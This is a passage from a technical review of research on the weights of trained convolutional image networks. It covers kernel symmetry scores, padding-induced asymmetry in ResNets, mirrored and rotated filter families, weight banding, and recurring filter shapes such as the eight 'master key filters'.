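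A kernel whose only nonzero weight is in the center therefore scores 1. The table shows the score calculation for two other kernels, one with a single nonzero weight in the top-left corner and the other a vertical-edge detector whose three rows are all (−1, 0, 1).

| Symmetry | Change in the corner kernel | Change in the edge detector |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 90° | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Rotation by 180° | 1.41 | 2 |
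| Rotation by 270° | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Left-right reflection | 1.41 | 2 |
| Top-bottom reflection | 1.41 | 0 |
| Reflection across the diagonal from top left | 0 | 1.41 |
| Reflection across the other diagonal | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| **Sum** | 8.49 | 9.66 |
| **Score** | 0.39 | 0.31 |

The edge detector scores lower because its mirror image is its negative, which is as far from the original as a mirror image can be. A kernel of nine independent random weights with mean zero scores about 0.4 on average, so a score near 0.4 is not evidence of symmetry.

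A kernel with nine equal weights also scores 1, so adding the same number to every weight raises the score without removing the directional pattern. Adding 1 to the edge detector gives rows of (0, 1, 2) and a score of 0.56. Adding 3 gives rows of (2, 3, 4) and a score of 0.82, although the right column still exceeds the left by 2. A high score can therefore mean either that a mean kernel has no directional pattern or that a shared offset outweighs the pattern.

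### Where the symmetry appears

Alsallakh and colleagues found low symmetry scores in a VGG-16 network with random initial weights, so the symmetry in trained networks comes from training. After training on ImageNet, VGG-16 and Inception-V3 had high scores in most layers. The first layer was less symmetric than the rest, and scores tended to rise with depth, especially in VGG networks. Classifiers trained on CIFAR and on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, were also consistently symmetric.

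The symmetry of the mean kernels depended on the task. A VGG-16 trained to count the heads visible in a picture did not develop highly symmetric mean kernels, but the same architecture trained to read digits in photographs of house numbers did in all but a few layers.

Alsallakh and colleagues suggest that symmetric kernels help with tasks such as classifying photographs of objects or scenes, where rotating the image does not change its class. They expect less benefit when rotation can change the label, as it can with letters. But their own two examples fit this account badly. The head counter had low symmetry even though rotating a picture does not change the number of heads in it, and the digit reader had high symmetry even though a 6 turned upside down becomes a 9. The head counter was a publicly available model, so its training settings may also have differed.

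Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, tested the role of the labels more directly. They trained a seven-layer convolutional network on three versions of MNIST, leaving out the digits 0, 1, 6 and 8, whose shapes have rotational symmetries. In the first version the digits were upright, in the second they were rotated at random by multiples of 90° and kept their labels, and in the third the network also had to report the rotation. To measure how well the features handled rotation, they rotated test images and checked whether the output of each channel matched a rotated output of some channel on the original image. By this measure, the three networks differed only in their late layers, so what the labels required had little effect on how the earlier layers handled rotation.

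Symmetric mean kernels also appeared in a VGG-based network trained on sound recordings from Audio Set rather than photographs. Such networks usually receive sound as a spectrogram, an image with time on one axis and frequency on the other. Rotating a spectrogram by 90° swaps time and frequency, which makes no sense for sound. It is hard to see how rotational symmetry could help with this task, so the kernels are probably not symmetric only because symmetry is useful.

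### Why ResNets lose symmetry in some layers

ResNets trained on ImageNet have symmetric mean kernels in most layers, but symmetry scores drop sharply in a few, mostly where the stride is 2. *Mind the Pad* (Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) had already traced this asymmetry to padding.

A row of four values with a zero added at each end has six positions. A kernel that is three wide and moves two positions at a time covers positions 1 to 3 and then 3 to 5. Another move would need a seventh position, so the kernel never reaches the zero on the right. A row of five values has seven positions with the added zeros, so the kernel covers 1 to 3, 3 to 5 and 5 to 7, and reaches both zeros.

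A ResNet halves the width and height of its grids five times. An image 224 pixels wide shrinks to 112, 56, 28, 14 and 7, so each halving starts from an even width and uses padding only on the left and top. During training, the left column of a kernel sometimes multiplies padding zeros, but the right column never does. The two columns therefore receive different gradients, and the kernels become lopsided.

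An image 225 pixels wide shrinks to 113, 57, 29, 15 and 8, so every step starts from an odd width and uses the padding on both sides. The same is true of any width that is 1 more than a multiple of 32. Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues enlarged the training images to 225 pixels by adding a one-pixel strip with no new information to a randomly chosen side. After retraining, most of the asymmetry was gone. Accuracy also rose by 0.30 to 0.61 percentage points in all five networks they tested, including ResNet-50, which went from 75.65% to 76.01%. Some of this gain might come from the larger final grid, which has 64 positions instead of 49.

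Other changes restore the symmetry without changing the image size:

- Circular padding fills the border with values from the opposite side of the grid, and reflection padding fills it with mirrored values from nearby.
- PartialConv treats the border as missing data and scales up the sum over the remaining positions. If three of nine positions are missing, it multiplies the sum by 1.5.
- Anti-aliased networks blur each grid before shrinking it.
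- Spatially balanced pooling also made the kernels symmetric again, even though the padding remained uneven.

VGG networks serve as a control because they shrink their grids by taking the largest value in each 2-by-2 block, which involves no weights or padding. Their mean kernels stayed mostly symmetric at 225 pixels too, even though 225 is the uneven size for a VGG network.

The lopsided kernels affect what a ResNet computes. In *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, Bökman and Kahl (2023) mirrored every kernel in a ResNet-50 trained on 224-pixel images, and its accuracy fell from 76.1% to 74.6%. A ResNet-50 trained on 225-pixel images kept its accuracy of 76.4% after the same change.

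Uneven padding can also cause errors that matter in practice. Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues began their study because a traffic-light detector would find a light in one video frame and miss it in the next. Padding had created a horizontal band where the detector could barely detect lights. It gave a clearly visible light in this band a score of only 7%, but found the same light easily when they shifted the picture up or down.

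### Segmentation with the asymmetry removed

Alsallakh and colleagues then asked whether removing the asymmetry makes a network more reliable. They used semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel. The baseline, a ResNet-50 segmentation network with ordinary zero padding, had sharp drops in symmetry at its stride-2 layers. They retrained it with PartialConv, which removed most of the asymmetry. They trained both versions on random crops and mirrored images.

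Flip consistency is the share of pixels that get the same class whether the image is mirrored before or after segmentation. Shift consistency is the same measure with the image shifted instead of mirrored. The accuracy measure is mean intersection over union (mIoU), which divides the overlap between the predicted and true regions of a class by the area of their union, then averages over the classes.

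| Network | mIoU | Flip consistency | Shift consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero padding | 60.5% | 91.42% | 95.42% |
| PartialConv | 60.7% | 93.61% | 98.06% |

The share of pixels that changed class after a shift fell from 4.58% to 1.94%, a large improvement. The gain in accuracy is too small to mean much with only one network of each kind.

These results don't show that symmetric kernels caused the improvement, because PartialConv changes more than the weights. Zero padding puts an artificial edge around every grid, and a network can use this edge to detect where an object is in the image. Moving the object then changes the features even if every kernel is symmetric. PartialConv weakens that edge in every layer, including those whose kernels were already symmetric, so it could improve shift consistency even if kernel symmetry had no effect.

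A better test would keep zero padding in both networks and train one on images of an even-padding size. This would make the kernels symmetric while leaving the artificial edges in place, but it would change where the stride-2 kernels land as well as their weights. On a row of even width, these positions are off-center, so mirroring the image changes which pixels line up with the middle of the kernel.

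The comparison between architectures has a similar problem. VGG networks are more shift-consistent than ResNets of similar accuracy, and anti-aliasing brings ResNets closer to VGG in shift consistency while making their mean kernels more symmetric. Alsallakh and colleagues take this as further evidence that symmetry matters. But anti-aliasing blurs feature maps before downsampling them, which makes the result less sensitive to small shifts whether or not the kernels are symmetric.

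### Opposite filters that cancel

A simpler explanation for the symmetry may be that filters with opposite directions cancel in the average. This is an inference from the published results, and Alsallakh and colleagues did not test it. If neither the training images nor the initial weights favor a direction, filters for edges that brighten toward the right should arise about as often as filters for edges that brighten toward the left. The mean kernel could then be symmetric even if training had no preference for simple or symmetric filters.

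A high score requires both cancellation and a symmetric part that the kernels share, which survives averaging. Random initial weights don't favor a direction either, but their mean kernel scores only about 0.4. Averaging shrinks the random pattern without removing it, and the score then divides by the mean kernel's length, which magnifies whatever is left.

This shared part can be small. Suppose every weight in a layer is a random number with a standard deviation of 1, plus an offset of 0.1. The individual kernels still score about 0.4. The mean kernel's score depends on how many kernels are averaged.

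| Channels in and out | Number of kernels | Approximate score of the mean kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 64 | 192 | 0.65 |
| 64 and 64 | 4,096 | 0.91 |
| 512 and 512 | 262,144 | 0.99 |

These are the sizes of the first, second and last convolutional layers of VGG-16, and the scores follow the reported pattern, in which the first layer is less symmetric and symmetry rises with depth. In this example, the later layers score higher only because they have more kernels, not because those kernels are more orderly.

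Ordinary training could produce such an offset. Every layer of VGG-16 after the first receives ReLU outputs, which are never negative and tend to be similar to their neighbors, so the nine weights of a kernel often get similar gradients and move up or down together. If the kernels in a layer move more in one direction than the other, a shared offset remains. This explanation would also account for the symmetry in the audio network, since it does not depend on rotated spectrograms being meaningful.

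Cancellation fits two other observations by Alsallakh and colleagues. They noticed that adding mirrored images to the training data made the mean kernels more symmetric, as expected if mirroring removes any remaining preference for left or right, and that drastically shrinking a network made them less symmetric. They suggest that symmetry may act as a regularizer in over-parameterized networks, but a smaller network also has fewer kernels to average. In the example above, cutting a layer from 64 channels to 8 would lower the score from 0.91 to roughly 0.55 without changing the individual kernels.

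Bruintjes and colleagues found a different effect of size. They trained residual networks of four widths on CIFAR-10 and measured how closely the features moved with the image when it shifted. In the intermediate layers, the features of wider networks followed the shifts less closely, and adding mirrored images made no clear difference. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they measured different things. But if a symmetric mean kernel were a sign that a network handles shifts well, we would expect size to affect both measures in the same way.

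The head counter remains a problem for this account because it has as many kernels as any other VGG-16, so the number of kernels cannot explain its low symmetry. Perhaps its images favor a direction, since people in photographs are nearly always upright, but the same is true of many objects in ImageNet. Scoring each of the seven symmetries separately would help test this account. If cancellation is the cause, training on mirrored images should improve left-right symmetry the most. Training a network on random labels would also help, because any symmetry that still appeared could not have arisen because it helps the network recognize objects.

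### Mirrored and rotated filters

If directional filters cancel in the average, trained networks should contain them in matching sets. Bökman and Kahl give an argument for why mirrored filters should come in pairs:

1. Copy a network before training and mirror every kernel in the copy.
2. Train the original on a sequence of images and the copy on the same sequence with every image mirrored.
3. The gradients in the copy are then mirror images of those in the original, so the copy remains an exact mirror image throughout training (apart from the stride-2 problem described above).

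If a mirrored image is as likely as the original, a training run and its mirrored counterpart are equally likely. Training therefore produces no left-right bias when averaged over many runs, although any single network could still be biased toward one side.

To rule this out, Bökman and Kahl use a 2022 conjecture by Entezari and colleagues that two networks trained on the same data usually end up almost equivalent once the channels of one are put in the right order. If this is true of a network and its mirror image, then mirroring all the kernels is nearly the same as reordering them, so each filter is either symmetric or has a mirrored counterpart. Reordering does not change the average, so the mean kernel must be close to its own mirror image, even if no individual kernel is symmetric.

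One test for mirror symmetry used VGG11 networks trained on CIFAR-10. A network's kernels were mirrored, the channels were reordered to match the original as closely as possible, and the weights of the two versions were averaged. If every filter has an exact mirrored twin, the merged network is the same as the original and loses no accuracy.

| Training | Test accuracy | Relative loss of accuracy after merging |
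|---|---|---|
| No mirrored images | 87.9% | 5.0% |
| Mirrored images | 90.1% | 4.0% |
| Mirrored images and a penalty | 89.2% | 0.2% |
| Mirror symmetry built into every layer | 89.9% | 0.1% |

The penalty in the third row discourages the network from giving different outputs for an image and its mirror image. With this penalty, almost every filter in the first layer was symmetric or had a clear twin. The twins were less exact in networks trained only on mirrored images. Merging two separately trained networks of this kind reduced performance by 5.1%, so a network was only slightly closer to its own mirror image than to an unrelated network. The nearly perfect pairs therefore came from the penalty, which is an explicit regularizer.

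The evidence from ImageNet is stronger. A ResNet-50 trained with mirrored images lost 2.9 percentage points of accuracy when merged with its mirror image. Other researchers had reported a loss of 20 points when merging two separately trained ResNet-50s.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, found families of related filters by examining individual neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. One family contains ten curve detectors, each tuned to a different orientation. When the researchers rotated an image that activated one of them, the others responded in turn. A curve detector receives positive weights from detectors of the same orientation in the previous layer and negative weights from those of the opposite orientation, and the spatial pattern of these weights rotates with the curve. *Group Crosscoders for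 Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024) describes a method that finds such families in InceptionV1 automatically.

The average of rotated copies of a kernel can be symmetric even if each copy is strongly directional. Four kernels that each have a single nonzero weight, in a different corner, score 0.39 each, but their average has equal weights in all four corners and scores 1. Similarly, the directional parts of four edge detectors rotated in 90° steps cancel, leaving only the symmetric part they share, if any.

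Rotated copies are most common in the early layers of InceptionV1. In the middle layers, Olah and colleagues found fewer of them and more left-right pairs, such as detectors for dog snouts that point left and right. This fits the training images, where small edges and curves appear at every angle but dogs are rarely upside down. Some families are also missing copies, so the cancellation in a real layer is unlikely to be exact.

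Bruintjes and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their digit experiments. In the early and middle layers, rotating an image usually moved a feature to a different channel. The networks had learned rotated copies of directional features more than features that are themselves symmetric.

### Symmetric filters without averaging

Some filters become symmetric on their own, so cancellation cannot explain every symmetric kernel. In *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs*, Bertoni, Montobbio and colleagues (2021) placed a layer with a single 11-by-11 filter in front of a convolutional network and trained the whole network on grayscale CIFAR-10 images. The filter developed a nearly circular pattern, even though the layer had no other kernels to cancel its asymmetries. Its correlation with a Laplacian of Gaussian, a standard circular filter whose center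 and surround have opposite signs, was 93.67%.

The architecture probably played a large part in this. All information about an image had to pass through that one filter, and a filter tuned to vertical edges would have weakened the horizontal ones. The next layer, which had 64 filters, developed sharply directional ones. When the researchers removed the single-filter layer, the new first layer contained a mixture of directional and round filters. They trained with weight decay and dropout, so the experiment does not show whether the circular pattern would appear without explicit regularizers.

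A symmetric mean kernel also does not imply that symmetric kernels would work better. Dzhezyan and Cecotti (2019), in *SymNet*, forced every kernel in a small digit classifier to have all eight symmetries of the square, which leaves a 5-by-5 kernel with 6 free weights instead of 25. Accuracy fell from 98.23% to 97.21% on MNIST, and it also fell on three sets of handwritten Indian digits. When kernels just had to look the same after a 180° rotation, which leaves 13 free weights, MNIST accuracy fell only to 98.00%. The fully symmetric networks had fewer weights as well as more symmetry, so either could explain their lower accuracy. But a network with only fully symmetric kernels cannot have a filter that responds to vertical edges and ignores horizontal ones.

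### Horizontal bands in the last layer

Some trained layers have a clear directional pattern that does not cancel out when averaged across neurons. In *Weight Banding*, Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021) examined the last convolutional layer of InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19. For each neuron, they reduced the input channels to three combinations and gave each a color. The weights formed horizontal stripes, meaning that a neuron used different channels at different heights but much the same channels on the left and right.

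The stripes were so uniform that the researchers first suspected a bug. To check, they trained a simplified network on images rotated by 90°, and the stripes became vertical. The direction therefore comes from the images, in which height carries information (the sky is usually above the ground).

The architecture also contributes. Most of these networks end with global average pooling, which replaces each channel's final grid with its average, discarding all information about position. Petrov and colleagues suggest that the stripes are a learned way to preserve some information about height before pooling removes it. When they took the pooling out of the simplified network, the stripes disappeared. However, removing it also gave the next layer 49 times as many weights, and the network overfitted, so pooling was not the only thing that changed. AlexNet also lacks both the pooling and the stripes.

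Two results fit this explanation less well. When the simplified network averaged each row but kept the rows separate, the pooling no longer removed information about height. The stripes disappeared from the last layer, as expected, but appeared in the layer before it. When Petrov and colleagues repeated their tests on the three standard networks, removing the pooling eliminated the stripes in InceptionV1 and ResNet50 but not in VGG19. Rotating the images rotated the stripes in all three.

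Averaging can hide this pattern. If a neuron uses one group of channels in its top row, another in the middle and a third at the bottom, the stripes are obvious when the groups have different colors. The mean kernel adds the groups together, so if they have similar total weight, all three rows look about the same. A layer can therefore have a nearly symmetric mean kernel even if every neuron in it distinguishes up from down.

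## Filter shapes that recur across trained networks

Averaging a layer's kernels hides most of what the layer has learned, because kernels with opposite patterns cancel. Researchers compare kernels one by one, often across many networks, to see which shapes they take. If unrelated networks learn the same few shapes, the cause must be something they share, such as the images, the small size of the kernels or the way training works.

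### Describing a kernel with a few numbers

Kernels differ in scale as well as shape, so *CNN Filter DB* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022) first divides each kernel by its largest absolute weight. Suppose a kernel has the rows (−0.04, 0.02, 0.08), (−0.06, 0.02, 0.10) and (−0.04, 0.02, 0.08). Dividing by 0.10 gives (−0.4, 0.2, 0.8), (−0.6, 0.2, 1) and (−0.4, 0.2, 0.8).

The next step, principal component analysis, finds the patterns along which a collection of kernels varies most. The researchers write each kernel as a row of nine numbers in a matrix, subtract the average row, and compute the singular value decomposition. The right singular vectors, v, are the principal components, and each is a 3-by-3 pattern. The squared singular values give each component's share of the variation.

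Suppose the average kernel is zero and two of the components are a uniform pattern, with 1/3 everywhere, and a left-right pattern, with three rows of (−0.41, 0, 0.41). Multiplying the rescaled kernel by each pattern position by position and summing the products gives coefficients of 0.6 and 1.63. Scaling each pattern by its coefficient and adding the results gives a kernel with three rows of (−0.47, 0.2, 0.87), which captures 98% of the rescaled kernel's squared size.

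Random weights provide the comparison. In a large set of kernels made of independent random weights, all nine components have nearly equal shares of about 11%. Gavrikov and Keuper summarize the shares a₁ to a₉ with an entropy:

H = −Σ aᵢ log₁₀ aᵢ

H is 0.95 when all nine components have equal shares of the variation and 0 when every kernel is a multiple of one pattern. If one component has 90% of the variation and the other eight split the rest equally, H is 0.23.

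### More than a billion kernels from 647 networks

Gavrikov and Keuper collected 1,464,797,156 kernels of size 3 by 3 from 21,436 layers in 647 networks. The networks covered 11 tasks and 71 datasets, although 355 of them were ImageNet classifiers. The main components of the kernels looked similar in most groups of networks.

The shift between two sets of kernels is a weighted average of how far the histograms of their coefficients diverge along each component. Components with more variation get more weight. Identical sets have a shift of 0. For two bell curves with the same center, a shift of 0.9 means that one is nearly twice as wide as the other.

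Retraining a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds produced shifts below 0.00053, equivalent to a difference in width of less than 2%. For MobileNetV2, the shifts stayed below 0.026. Across all pairs of networks in the collection, the average shift along the first component alone was 0.90. Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that the kernels depend little on task or image type, and they attribute most of the remaining shifts to layers full of unused or repetitive kernels. That explanation is uncertain because removing such layers showed no clear link between them and shift size.

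Networks for classification, segmentation, object detection and image generation had similar distributions of filter shapes, partly because segmentation and detection networks usually contain a classification network. The clearest exceptions were GAN discriminators, which learn to tell generated images from real ones and whose kernels looked almost random.

To see how the shapes form, Gavrikov and Keuper saved a ResNet-9 every ten epochs. At the start, the coefficients followed a bell curve along every component. During training, the spread along the major components stayed about the same while the spread along the minor ones shrank. So in this network, the shapes emerged largely because training suppressed the less common patterns.

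Two measures identify layers that are poorly used after training. The first is the share of kernels whose nine weights are all close to zero. This share averaged 12% and exceeded one half in 9.9% of layers. The second is the entropy, which averaged 0.69 and fell from about 0.75 in early layers to 0.5 in late ones. A layer counts as random-looking if its entropy exceeds a threshold that depends on its number of kernels. For a layer with 4,096 kernels, the threshold is about 0.95.

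Networks much larger than CIFAR-10 required had many near-zero kernels, and the entropy of their last layers was close to 0. Gavrikov and Keuper presume that regularization produced these kernels, which fits the link between weight decay and vanishing filters. Networks trained to withstand images deliberately altered to mislead them had more varied kernels throughout and almost no near-zero kernels in their deeper layers.

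### Depthwise filters and their clusters

A depthwise layer has one kernel per channel, whereas an ordinary convolutional layer has one for every pair of input and output channels. The depthwise layer therefore does not mix channels, and a 1-by-1 (pointwise) convolution then combines them at each position. With 96 channels and 7-by-7 kernels, an ordinary layer has 451,584 weights, while the depthwise and pointwise pair has 13,920 (4,704 depthwise and 9,216 pointwise). All the spatial processing happens in the 96 depthwise kernels, each of which is a complete filter.

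These filters look far more orderly than ordinary kernels. In *Unveiling the Unseen*, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024) gathered more than a million of them at each of two sizes, 5 by 5 and 7 by 7. They subtracted each filter's average weight, scaled the result to length 1, and trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, to describe each filter with a single number between 0 and 1. When they decoded evenly spaced numbers, they got a continuous range of shapes, in which they labeled ten recurring patterns by eye.

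Most of the patterns resemble Gaussians and their derivatives. A Gaussian is a round bump:

G(x, y) = e^(−(x² + y²)/2σ²)

where σ sets the width. Subtracting a wide bump from a narrow one gives a bright center with a dark surround, which responds to spots. The derivative of such a shape in the horizontal direction is positive on one side and negative on the other, so it responds to vertical edges. Babaiee and colleagues also found crosses, which became more common in the later layers of ConvNeXt V2, a modern convolutional design.

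A 7-by-7 filter counted as matched if its cosine similarity with at least one decoded shape was 0.7 or higher. By this standard, 97% of the filters in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny matched, compared with 81% in HorNet Tiny and 57% in a ConvMixer, two other depthwise designs. The standard is loose, because a similarity of 0.7 leaves about half of a filter's variation unexplained. But a match would rarely happen by chance, since a random 7-by-7 filter typically has a similarity of only about 0.14, positive or negative, with any given shape.

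Babaiee and colleagues suggest that more accurate networks have a larger share of matching filters. This holds between some designs but not within ConvNeXt V2, where the Huge version is more accurate than the Tiny one (86.3% against 83.0% on ImageNet) but has a smaller share of matching filters (82% against 97%).

Two EfficientNets (also a depthwise design) trained from different seeds had similar proportions of each pattern in each layer. In a ConvMixer, the patterns appeared gradually over the first 50 epochs, starting with the bright center. The researchers also trained a ConvMixer that started from Gaussian-type filters instead of random weights. After 50 epochs, 96% of its filters matched the patterns, and its accuracy was 69.0%, compared with 66.4% for the one started from random weights, although they ran this comparison only once. The proportions in each layer barely changed during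 training, so a network can also have these shapes because it started with them.

### Eight filters in place of thousands

To find out how few filter shapes a network needs, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, replaced every depthwise filter y in trained networks with the closest filter of the form ax + b, where x is one of a few templates. If x has mean 0 and length 1, the best a is the sum of the products of corresponding entries of x and y, and the best b is the mean of y. For the 3-by-3 kernel above and the left-right template, a is 1.63 and b is 0.2.

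They started with 50 templates spread evenly over the autoencoder's range and repeatedly dropped the one whose removal reduced accuracy least. Accuracy in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny did not fall much until about eight remained. After refining the search around the best ten, they settled on eight "master key filters". The table shows ImageNet accuracy (%) after the replacement, with no further training.

| Network | Learned filters | Original | 50 even templates | 10 even templates | 8 selected | 8 random |
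|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 Pico | 2,944 | 80.3 | 75.0 | 23.4 | 73.1 | 0.11 |
| ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | 6,624 | 83.0 | 75.4 | 1.0 | 76.7 | 0.10 |
| ConvNeXt V2 Huge | 49,632 | 86.3 | 84.0 | 2.0 | 82.8 | 0.09 |
| HorNet Tiny | 11,488 | 82.3 | 79.4 | 66.3 | 76.0 | 0.96 |
| HorNet Small | 17,232 | 83.5 | 81.3 | 70.5 | 78.1 | 1.0 |

The HorNet results are the most informative because the search never used that design. The failure of random filters, which Babaiee and colleagues also cite, is weaker evidence that the eight shapes are special. Ten templates taken from the learned range failed almost as badly in ConvNeXt V2, so natural shapes can also cause a near-total loss of accuracy. The pointwise weights had adapted to the original filters, and any poor substitute can ruin accuracy when the network cannot readjust.

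Babaiee and colleagues therefore also trained networks from the start with the eight filters frozen. Training could still adjust an offset for each filter and the rest of the network. Four sizes of ConvNeXt V2 scored 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points higher than with ordinary training, while HorNet Tiny scored 81.8% instead of 82.3%. *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, an earlier paper from the group, had found that frozen filters from networks trained on other datasets also work well.

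### Replacing the learned shapes with formulas

Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025), in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, replaced the eight filters with mathematical ones. All of these start from T, a version of the Gaussian designed for a pixel grid:

- Filters 1 to 4 are differences between neighboring positions, such as T(m + 1, n) − T(m, n), one for each direction.
- Filters 5 and 6 are centered differences, ½[T(m + 1, n) − T(m − 1, n)] and its vertical counterpart.
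- Filter 7 sharpens the image by subtracting a blurred measure of its curvature.
- Filter 8 is T itself.

The learned filters fit these models well in some respects. In the horizontal derivative of a Gaussian, the weights (ignoring signs) have exactly twice as much variance horizontally as vertically. This ratio is 2.08 in learned filter 5, and the vertical-to-horizontal ratio in filter 6 is 2.05. Filters 1 to 4 fit less closely, with centers 0.56 to 0.69 positions from the middle rather than the ideal 0.5.

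Lindeberg and colleagues chose the widths in several ways, and got better accuracy by matching the spread of each learned filter than by minimizing the difference between individual weights. With the best widths, a ConvNeXt V2 Tiny with idealized filters was almost as accurate on ImageNet as one with learned filters, and letting training adjust the widths made little difference. The irregular details of the learned filters therefore contribute little to accuracy.

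The best-fitting width for filter 8 is about 0.6 pixels, which puts 95% of its weight in the central 3-by-3 block of its 7-by-7 grid.

### Shared components in ordinary convolutions

Individual ordinary kernels look disorderly, but as a group they have a similar structure. In *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, Guth and Ménard (2024) trained VGG-11 networks and measured how the weights at different positions of a kernel vary together, averaging over all pairs of channels. This gives each layer a covariance matrix, whose eigenvectors are the principal components of the layer's kernels.

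The leading eigenvectors were much the same in every layer from the second on. They were also similar for kernels of size 3, 5 and 7, and for networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They appeared, slightly distorted, in a network trained on random ImageNet labels. That run had no weight decay, data augmentation or batch normalization, so none of these is necessary for the pattern.

Part of this agreement follows from symmetry alone, an argument Guth and Ménard do not make. Consider a row of three weights whose covariance matrix stays the same when left and right switch places:

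| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Left** | a | b | c |
| **Middle** | b | d | b |
| **Right** | c | b | a |

Multiplying this matrix by (−1, 0, 1) gives (a − c) times (−1, 0, 1), so the left-right pattern is an eigenvector whatever the values of a, b, c and d. If neither the training nor its images favor left or right, two networks can share this component and still have learned quite different kernels. The rest of the information is in the eigenvalues, which measure how much each pattern matters, and Guth and Ménard found that these differed between layers.

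They then tested how much the network needs to learn its spatial patterns. They used the five leading eigenvectors and their negatives as ten frozen filters, applied all ten to every channel, and trained only the pointwise weights. The network recovered most of its usual performance.

Comparing the pointwise weights is harder, because two networks that start from different seeds store the same information in different channels. Guth and Ménard fed the same images to both networks and searched for the rotation A that minimizes the average of

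‖Aφ(x) − φ′(x)‖²

where φ(x) and φ′(x) are the two networks' features for image x. If w is a set of incoming weights in the first network, the corresponding weights in the second should be close to Aw. For example, if the second network has merely swapped two channels, A swaps them back.

Before this alignment, the second-layer weights of two networks appeared unrelated. Afterward, their leading components were very similar, and these components accounted for nearly all of the networks' accuracy. Networks trained on different datasets also had similar components across a range of layers, although less so in the deepest ones.

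The labels affected the pointwise weights much more than the spatial patterns. Networks trained on two different sets of random labels had similar pointwise weights in roughly the first five layers. But the similarity between networks trained on true labels and those trained on random labels was only about 0.2, on a scale where 0 is the level for a random rotation and 1 is the most the measurement could detect. The spatial patterns are therefore almost no help in telling whether a network has learned its task or memorized its labels.

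### Images, kernel size and the optimizer

A small grid makes recurring shapes likely. Frija-Altarac, in *The Mechanics of CNN Filtering with Rectification*, found that slowly varying patterns dominate small kernels, but a 3-by-3 grid can represent few other patterns. If we subtract each kernel's average weight and compare the result with eight perpendicular templates, a random 3-by-3 kernel has an average similarity of 0.65 with the closest template (or its negative), compared with only 0.26 for a random 7-by-7 kernel. The 7-by-7 clusters are therefore much stronger evidence of a learned preference than the 3-by-3 ones. Babaiee and colleagues also saw Gaussian-type shapes in the center of some 27-by-27 filters, so a small grid cannot be the whole explanation.

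The images probably matter because neighboring pixels tend to have similar values. Neighboring weights then get similar gradients, as with the shared offset in mean kernels, so they change together and form smooth patterns. This doesn't require useful labels, which fits the result with random labels.

However, the direct evidence about images is mixed. In *CNN Filter DB*, networks trained on computer-generated fractals did not show the usual decline in spread toward the minor components. Babaiee and colleagues found no clear patterns in a ConvMixer trained on ten ImageNet classes, or in one trained on CIFAR-10, and suggested that the shapes appear only when the training images are varied. But ten classes contain only about 13,000 images, so 200 epochs on them amount to roughly two epochs on all of ImageNet, and the network may have had too few updates. Guth and Ménard did find the usual components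 in VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10.

Hadji and Wildes (2020), in *Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters*, argue that the convolutional architecture explains edge-like filters better than the structure of images does. One could test this by training the same network on photographs and on images of random pixels, then comparing the filters. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained networks on random pixels that would have suited this test, but they measured only how well the networks fitted their training data.

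The training objective also affects filter shapes. *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (2026) examines networks trained without class labels to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image. When the alterations were shifts, almost all of the 256 learned filters were sinusoids (regular waves), whereas left-right flips led to some filters that combined two sinusoids. The images were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the alterations. The networks also learned sinusoids from photographs of faces, even though the statistics of such photographs vary strongly with position.

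No particular optimizer seems to be necessary, since ConvNeXt V2 uses AdamW and Guth and Ménard used SGD with momentum. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compared four learning rules on CIFAR-10, including ordinary gradient training, but none made the first-layer filters much more wave-like than random weights. The average score was 1.99 with ordinary training and 1.73 for random weights, with standard deviations of about 0.5. Because no rule produced the structure in this experiment, the results can't show which rules are able to produce it.

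### Whether networks need these shapes

The frozen-filter experiments show that a few simple shapes are sufficient for good accuracy, but they don't show that these shapes are necessary. Babaiee and colleagues tested random filters only in networks that had already finished training. A test of necessity would train the rest of the network with other shapes held fixed and check whether it still reaches good accuracy.

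Guth and Ménard cite a 2022 study by Cazenavette and colleagues that froze the spatial filters at their random initial values and trained the channel mixing. Performance was similar to that of ordinary training, so smooth filter shapes are not necessary for good accuracy, at least in the networks studied. Pointwise weights can make up for poor shapes if enough different filters process similar channels, because nine random 3-by-3 kernels can almost always be combined to form any other 3-by-3 kernel.

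Good filter shapes might still make learning easier. In *Understanding the Covariance Structure of Convolutional Filters*, Trockman, Willmott and Kolter (2022) use the structure they found in trained filters to draw better random initial weights. They report that this helps most with large kernels, where random weights are least likely to be smooth.

Fixed filters can also lower accuracy slightly. In *Efficient CNN Architecture Design Guided by Visualization*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) trained a small depthwise network on ImageNet using standard edge detectors and blurs, rather than filters taken from a trained network. Accuracy was 67.6% with learned filters, 66.2% with six edge detectors and two blurs, and 64.4% with only four edge detectors in the main layers. But when only the filters that shrink the image were fixed, as blurs, accuracy was 68.0%, slightly higher than with learned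 filters.

The eight master key filters helped most on small datasets. On about 2,000 photographs of flowers, ConvNeXt Tiny reached 85.1% accuracy with the eight frozen filters and 75.7% with ordinary training. On 3,680 photographs of pets, the frozen filters raised accuracy from 65.4% to 81.8%. These gains may come partly from freezing the filters, which leaves fewer weights to overfit, and from selecting the eight for their accuracy on ImageNet. Training on the same photographs with frozen random filters would show how much the shapes contribute.

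## Fully connected networks that learn a convolutional structure

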